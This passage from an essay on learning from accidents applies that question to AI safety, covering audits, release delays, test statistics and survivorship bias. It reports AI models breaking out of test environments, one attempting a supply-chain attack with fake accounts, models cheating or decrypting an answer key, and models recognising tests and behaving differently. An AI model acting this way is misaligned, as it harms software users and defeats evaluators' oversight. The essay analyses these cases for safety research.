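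Developers would not know which of these situations they were in, but they could get a clue from the number of failed attempts. On average, a pass would take about 2 attempts in the first case and 17 in the second, so a pass after a long series of failures should worry them. According to the essay, developers with excellent versions of every audit might plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three audits could go wrong after a handful of cycles.

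To test the audits, one group of researchers could build a misaligned model and try to get it past them. If the model passes, the audits need improvement. If the audits catch it, this is only weak evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

According to the essay, both main assumptions will probably start to fail once AIs reason much better than people, because such AIs might evade audits in ways no human tester would think of. The hope is that by then AIs at the level of human experts will be doing much of the safety research. The TASTE results suggest that in late 2026 AIs still needed people to choose what to work on.

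### Delays and waiting periods

Finding the cause of a failure and retraining a model take time, and competition pressures developers to move on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

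Amodei also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

The immediate effect is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

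The benefit of a waiting period depends on what people do with it. Fourteen days is enough to run many tests and read their results, but Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in. A longer wait would not have helped unless someone looked at the right transcripts, and a good search could have found the incident within a day. Even a 90-day wait would be too short to reveal a harm as slow to appear as kuru.

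### Would an accident teach the world in time?

Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Many people expect governments to take stronger action only after an AI does serious damage. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines several ways humanity might survive, including one in which such damage prompts governments to act.

"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AIs might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the AIs whose goals do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. In the second case, raising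 the chance of a ban to 50% would reduce the risk to about 36%, so an accident that made a ban likely could make humanity much safer.

An accident could help by convincing people that the danger is real and by giving rival governments and companies something obvious to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it. Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of a ban depends on the size of the accident, whether an AI clearly caused it, and whether a small change could have prevented it. Small accidents are likely but easy to ignore. An accident that killed half of humanity would surely lead to a ban, but an accident that large is much less likely to happen without killing everyone.

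The break-ins of 2026 meet only one of these conditions. AI models clearly carried them out, but the damage was limited, and people could blame a software flaw, a configuration error or an internet connection that AISI had left on. Developers fixed these problems and continued. Soviet authorities likewise responded to Chernobyl with new operating rules for the same type of reactor.

The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and people have not banned cars or most polluting devices. Cappelen and colleagues add that none of the successful lessons has yet lasted close to a thousand years, as a ban on powerful AI might have to.

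They also see a conflict between preventing accidents and learning from them. In their "Crucial Scenario", an AI capable of destroying a small city appears in 2030, and a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI. By 2040 developers have built an AI that can get past the same technology, and it destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have stopped AI development in time.

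This is not a reason to let disasters happen. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a particular accident averts immediate harm, even if it may barely change the chance of a ban. They suggest "accident leveraging", or preparing to turn any accident or near-accident into support for a ban. A near-accident would be far better to learn from, but people may find it easier to dismiss.

The philosopher Vredenburgh replied that some dangers give no suitable warning. She drew on a distinction between "decisive" risks, which come from one abrupt event, and risks that build up as connected institutions come to depend on AI. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. As long as they could borrow from one another, individual shortfalls caused no disaster and prompted no stricter rules. Regulators later introduced stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope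 with a shock before one arrives. Vredenburgh thinks people need similar ways to measure how vulnerable AI is making society.

She also objected to hoping for accidents. A regulator who kept safety rules loose so that an accident would win support for a ban would be using the victims merely as a means to protect others. If regulators refuse to do that, an accident of the right size at the right time is largely a matter of luck.

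### Could safety work make the first disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the conflict further in *AI Safety* by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher before it happens, so she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

The argument about AI has four premises. A serious failure, meaning one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will happen sooner or later. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Finally, people should not do things they expect to make matters worse. Together these premises imply that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, a surprising conclusion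 from plausible premises, and want critics to say which premise is false.

An optimist could reject the first premise and argue that safety will improve faster than danger grows. One reply is that every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices, that near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve, and that danger will sometimes get ahead even if safety usually leads. This becomes a serious problem over a long enough period, since a 0.1% annual risk compounds to about 63% over a thousand years.

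Someone could instead accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nets can fail too, and that limiting damage may encourage developers to build stronger AIs. They concede that some measures might still be a good idea overall, like handles fixed to the rock that help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall.

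Another objection is that later disasters matter too, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though this makes the first successful attack much larger. They reply that the comparison fits AI only if the later disasters will happen whatever people do, which nobody can be sure of.

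Suppose that without safety work an AI would soon kill 10,000 people, and that with it any first disaster would come much later and kill a billion. If the early disaster were certain to prevent the later one, safety work would save lives on average only if it kept the chance of the later disaster below 1 in 100,000. But if people would rebuild and carry on after the early disaster, they could suffer both. The 10,000 deaths would then hardly affect the comparison, which would depend mainly on whether the early disaster or the safety work did more to reduce the chance of the later one.

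Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn enough from failures, and argue that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. The second argument assumes that each climb starts from the ground. But AI developers who had a disaster would still have their computers, methods and trained staff, so they could soon return to the level at which they failed. Unless the disaster led to a lasting ban or a much better understanding of alignment, withholding safety measures would have led to 10,000 deaths and achieved very little.

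The argument is strongest against measures that suppress small failures while people learn little from them. If a developer quietly fixes each fault, its AI looks safe and may attract more money for building a stronger one. The argument is weaker against audits and published incident reports, because these let people learn from a failure before it has killed anyone. Anthropic, for example, learned from OpenAI's disclosure in July, which gave it more reason to search its own transcripts.

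## What the cases share and where alignment differs

Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's break-in because everyone survived it and OpenAI could explain what had happened. People needed similar conditions to learn from poisonous roots, tsunamis and kuru. The table compares six of these conditions.

| Condition | Where people had it | Where they lacked it | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
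| Survivors who can report | Simeulue after the 1907 tsunami | No case, though a burning atmosphere would have left none | Yes so far, but none after a successful takeover |
| Harm that people can trace to its cause | Sickness within hours of eating raw cassava | Kuru, which appeared years after the feast | Often traceable to a model, less often to what in its training was responsible |
| A milder form or a warning sign | Fish poisoning in Fijian adults | Kuru feasts, after which nobody felt ill | Many small failures, perhaps of a different kind from a fatal one |
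| Other groups to copy | Ghizo, where some families came from islands that remembered tsunamis | The first people to enter a new continent | Rival developers, but no second humanity |
| Stable conditions between lesson and use | Simeulue, where strong shaking again came before the wave | Cassava in a drought, and Chernobyl at low power | New models every few months, some of which recognise tests |
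| Time | Cassava in the Amazon, over thousands of years | The cattle-killing, which lasted 13 months | Usually weeks or months between models |

People sometimes managed without one of the six conditions. The neighbours of the South Fore stopped eating kuru victims without learning what caused the disease. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could calculate the risk instead of studying an earlier fire. AI developers cannot calculate their risk in this way, so they depend more on the six conditions.

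### A hundred villages and one civilisation

Suppose 100 villages each run an independent 10% risk of a fatal error, such as mistaking a deadly root for a safe one. On average, 10 villages are lost, and the other 90 can find out what the dead ate. If a single civilisation takes the same risk, the expected loss of life is also 10%, but there is a 10% chance that nobody is left to learn from the error.

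The difference grows if the danger returns. Suppose it comes once a generation, and the surviving villages learn enough from the first round to reduce their risk to 1%. After five generations, about 86 of the 100 villages remain. A civilisation that survived the first round has not seen a fatal failure, so it may not know what to change. A civilisation whose risk stays at 10% has about a 59% chance of surviving all five generations.

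The villages have this advantage only if they don't all make the same mistake. If they all use one procedure with a hidden flaw, there may be a 10% chance of losing all 100 at once. The Xhosa believers moved their country towards this kind of shared risk when they pressed everyone to kill their cattle.

Like the villages, AI developers can learn from each other's failures when those failures harm only a few people, because the others can read about them and change their own practices. This doesn't work if a single failure could kill everyone. A village that refuses a suspicious root is safe whatever its neighbours eat, so having more villages makes it likelier that some survive. But a cautious AI company's staff would die along with everyone else if a rival's AI took over, so each additional company running that risk makes humanity less likely to survive. If five companies each ran an independent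 10% risk, the chance of at least one fatal failure would be about 41%.

Researchers disagree about how often an AI's failure would be this complete. Collier thinks people might survive some very serious failures, while Yudkowsky doubts that several rival AIs would restrain one another.

### Tracing a failure, and what a small one reveals

The incident at AISI in July 2026 was much easier to trace than kuru. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's programs rely on. It submitted malicious code, then created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

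AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI could then resume most of its testing. AISI described the changes in the hope that others doing similar work can use them, much as families from other islands shared their knowledge on Ghizo.

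It takes longer to explain why a model chose to do something than to find out what it did. On 23 October, AISI published its investigation of the alignment failures behind the incident. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed 17 days later. Christiano was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that researchers could make real progress on such explanations before the critical try.

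Small failures have changed at least one developer's view of the larger danger without a catastrophe. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

But a milder failure is a good warning only if it has the same cause as the serious one. Fijian adults who fall ill after eating moray learn something useful for pregnant women, because the same toxin harms both. The break-ins that Anthropic investigated showed developers how a model behaves when its instructions wrongly describe its targets as simulated. Developers learned less about a model that understands its situation and is waiting for a chance to take over. Barak expects larger and larger failures to give warning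 of such a model, but Yudkowsky doubts that the warnings would be enough.

### How quickly the lessons go out of date

METR (2026) had trouble keeping up with the models it was testing. In June it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it would have had to develop more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded from these results, past trends and some information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

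Five months later, METR (2026) judged in a second summary that Mythos 5.2 was a "substantial step" above Anthropic's September model on tasks with checkable answers. METR had made these observations on 23 September, more than six weeks before the summary came out. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

Evaluators have to write harder tests while developers train stronger models. Kuru took so long to appear that even 30 years gave the South Fore little time to learn. AI failures usually appear much sooner, so developers may need less time, but nobody knows whether the most dangerous ones will appear that soon. Amodei would add waiting periods between models to give developers more time, while Yudkowsky opposes attempting superintelligence with today's methods.

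### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely will often get through 300 tests by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The chance of a clean record is 5% when the rate *p* is about 1%, and smaller when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound.

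After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any *n* above 30. If a surgeon has done 50 operations without a disaster, the true disaster rate could plausibly still be as high as 6%.

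For AI, even a 1% failure rate may be far too high. A model that fails 1% of the time is almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Developers who wanted an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate would need about three million tests with no failures.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the next case resembles them. Three hundred versions of one scenario may reveal little more than a single test. A cook who has served 300 safe meals from well-watered cassava knows little about roots grown in a drought. An AI's first real chance to take over would differ from every earlier test at least in that the AI could succeed. If that difference changes what the AI does, no number of clean tests can provide a useful bound.

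### A hazard that may recognise the test

AI models may behave differently when they are being watched, as drivers do when they slow down near a speed camera. No natural hazard does this. A cassava root is just as poisonous when a cook tests it, and a tsunami is just as large when people are watching.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model a few questions about whether it was looking at a test. They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same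 company's older ones.

This shows what models can do when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. They may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) but disclosed this more often (in 11% of interactions).

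*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six models whose internal workings anyone can examine. The models' internal activity differed between test questions and ordinary conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model had recognized a test, and the internal activity poorly predicted which answers would show one.

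Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour, and Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. They cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that awareness of being tested made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in a safety test.

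The effect can also change from one model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an apparent exception four days after peralice posted that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. In one test environment, Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

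Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Heidari and colleagues describe two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find an answer by searching the web, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The test had 1,266 problems, so this was rare, but it would make the model look more capable than it was.

If a model can recognise tests, the rule of three can give an upper bound on its failure rate that is much too low. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 clean tests, only about 60 provide evidence of what it does when it believes the situation is real, so the upper bound rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no upper bound.

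Researchers have some ways to deal with models that act differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do this. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

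Developers can also aim for a model that recognises tests but behaves the same way regardless, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude. Such a model's test results would be valid even if it recognised every test. This property is hard to confirm, because researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it was sure nobody was testing it.

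### The cultures nobody can ask

The record of how cultures learned about deadly hazards has a different problem: it comes mostly from cultures that survived. Suppose 1,000 bands of people enter unfamiliar country, 400 learn to avoid the local poisons in time, and the other 600 die out. An anthropologist who later visits the survivors' descendants will find working food rules in every group. She could easily conclude that people nearly always learn in time, although most of these bands did not.

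This is survivorship bias, treating those who survived something as typical of everyone who faced it. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) gives the example of David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because David would have found some centenarians even if the diet were not healthy. If he had instead picked the ten at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

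The Tukanoans and the Simeulue islanders are more like the centenarians that David sought out. Researchers study them partly because their practices work, so these cases show that inherited practices can protect people, but not how often they do. Even the failures in the record, such as kuru and the cattle-killing, left survivors who could describe them. The study of Ghizo came closer to a fair sample because it included villages where many people died and others where nobody did. A better study would list every village within reach of a wave and count the outcomes.

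The record can also make people look worse at learning than they are. Disasters attract researchers, while a village that stops eating a poisonous root may leave nothing to study. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The six conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is.

### The anthropic shadow

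Humanity as a whole is a survivor too. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped them out. The "shadow" covers events that people can't find in their own past because they wouldn't have been alive to look.

Their main example is a supervolcano like Toba in Sumatra, which erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. Let *P* be the chance of such an eruption in a given period and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. If people exist afterwards, the probability that an eruption happened is

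*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, and imagine 200 planets like Earth. An eruption strikes 100 of them. People survive on 10 of those and on all 100 planets without an eruption. Of the 110 planets that still have people, 10 had an eruption, or 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

The gap widens as the catastrophe gets deadlier. If nobody could survive it, no planet that still had people would have one in its history, however common such catastrophes were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

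Thomas thinks this is a mistake. He agrees that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But surviving for a long time is evidence that the rate is low, since people would probably have died out if deadly eruptions were common. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so over a long enough period the observed rate is a good estimate of the true one.

Suppose, for example, that the geological record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. If the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period, the probability of exactly one eruption is about 39%. If the true chance is 1 in 2, it is about 0.5%. People had the same 10% chance of surviving that one eruption in either case, so their survival does not favour either rate. The record therefore supports 1 in 11 about 72 times as strongly as 1 in 2. The factor of 5.5 is correct for predicting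 what survivors will see when the true rate is known, but people studying the past have to infer the rate from what survivors saw.

Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, safe from Earth's volcanoes. She studies Earth's history and finds some eruptions but no fatal one. Jill would have survived to notice a fatal eruption, so there is no shadow over her evidence, and she can estimate the rate in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological record. The only relevant thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason for this to change his estimate.

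His argument depends partly on how people should reason about their own place in the world, and he acknowledges that philosophers still dispute this. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, also concluded that the simple approach is probably fine, though its author warned that many smart people accept the shadow argument and that the essay might be missing something.

If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need their correction when they estimated the risk of cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth. Their method implied an average of at least 2.5 billion years between such disasters. Thomas uses the 13.7 billion years since the big bang, in which none has struck here, and gets an average of at least 4.5 billion years by what amounts to the rule of three, applied to years instead of tests.

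His reply does not remove the survivorship bias in the study of cultures. Like David, anthropologists who visit living peoples choose groups that survived, whereas Jack uses the whole history of his own planet.

Humanity's long survival is not reassuring about AI either. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 67,000 a year. But for nearly all of that time, no AI existed that could have attempted a takeover. On Thomas's view, each generation of models that people survive does count as evidence of safety, but there have been few of them. After ten generations without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk from the next would still be about 26%, and that bound would hold only if the next generation resembled the first ten.
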